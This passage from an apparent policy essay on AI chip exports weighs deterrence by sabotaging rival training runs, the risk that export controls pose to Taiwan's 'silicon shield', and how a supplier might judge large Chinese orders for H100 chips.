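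A state would start with spying, then secretly disrupt training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply. It would resort to missiles only after these steps. To keep a crisis from spreading, states would agree on the steps in advance, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacked a data center that only served ordinary users.

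If this worked, selling chips to a great-power rival would be less dangerous, because the rival couldn't safely use them to seek domination. Hendrycks and colleagues still oppose a policy of selling to anyone who can pay, including adversaries. They want governments to track advanced chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states that threats might not deter. They also want the United States to make more of its own chips in case it loses access to Taiwan's.

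Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would reliably deter rivals. Nuclear deterrence discourages an unmistakable act, the launch of a weapon, whereas AI improves gradually and a dangerous training run can look like an ordinary one. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting the threshold for sabotage among the problems that have no tidy solution. Gan cites work by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum on how technical advances can make deterrence temporary. He also models a different threat, in which a leader says it will restart its paused program if its rival cheats. If a renewed race would carry an 80% risk of catastrophe, a leader that catches its rival cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting, so the threat isn't believable.

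When developers rent compute, the cloud provider can stop a suspicious run, which is a milder response than sabotage. But a government planning a bid for dominance would know this and run the project on chips at home.

### Whether chip controls endanger Taiwan

TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Many people have argued that Taiwan's chipmaking protects the island, an idea known as the "silicon shield". China gets about a third of its semiconductors from Taiwan, according to Asia Times, and an attack would interrupt that supply. Other countries that need the chips would also have a reason to help defend Taiwan.

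Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that export controls are weakening the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. Once China can't buy TSMC's most advanced chips, it would lose less by stopping their production, while the United States would lose its main advantage in AI. They think the United States is unlikely to stop depending on Taiwan's factories before 2030, so Beijing might see a limited period in which an attack would do the most damage to American AI.

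Others, including analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, point out that China couldn't use the factories if it captured them, because they need continuing supplies of American and allied equipment. War on the Rocks published a similar argument, that invasion would become attractive only if TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone. This is a good answer to the fear that China would invade to take the factories, but it doesn't answer Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, because China could slow American AI just by stopping the factories.

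Their argument has other limits, some of which they acknowledge. They expect politics to matter most in Beijing's decision, and mention China's weak economy, doubts about its army and the possibility that its leaders don't expect decisive AI soon. The controls also don't cover most of the chip trade. China still bought 53.8% of Taiwan's semiconductor exports in 2023, down from 61.2% in 2020, according to ISDP's *The Silicon Shield Erosion*, which attributes the fall partly to China's push to make more chips. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a restrained American foreign policy, considers the chip industry a weak motive for invasion and a weak deterrent to it.

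The controls therefore probably give China slightly more reason to attack, but they are far from decisive. Nvidia couldn't restore the shield by selling more H200s, because Beijing itself has kept most of them out.

### What a supplier could do without knowing who is right

If American developers test their models for longer when their lead grows and cut the tests short when a strong Chinese model appears, that would support withholding chips to protect the lead. The case for supplying Chinese developers would be stronger if those that lost access to compute cut their safety work more than those that kept it, or if Beijing accepted limits on training only after its developers had caught up. Researchers could also check whether Chinese military pressure on Taiwan rises after new chip controls or mainly after elections and American arms sales.

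Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to slow the advance of AI, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Chinese models were only months behind at the time, so a close race doesn't prevent rivals from wanting restraint. But a company can support a joint slowdown without giving anything up until it has to slow down.

A supplier can judge an order better by its size and purpose than by a general theory of the race. A Chinese translation service that rents 757 H100s uses less than 0.03% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies have, so refusing it would hardly affect the gap between the two sides. Refusing an order of 100,000 H100s for one developer's next training run could affect the gap, and a supplier has reason to hold back such an order unless there is a credible way to limit or monitor the training.

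A supplier that refuses the order to protect an American lead should also care how its American customers use the time that lead gives them. If it sells the same 100,000 chips to those customers and they use them to race one another, it has given up the original sale without making anyone safer. If it decides to stop supplying an existing customer, it should do so gradually and say what would make it resume, because a rival that expects to lose its chips for good has less reason to hold back.
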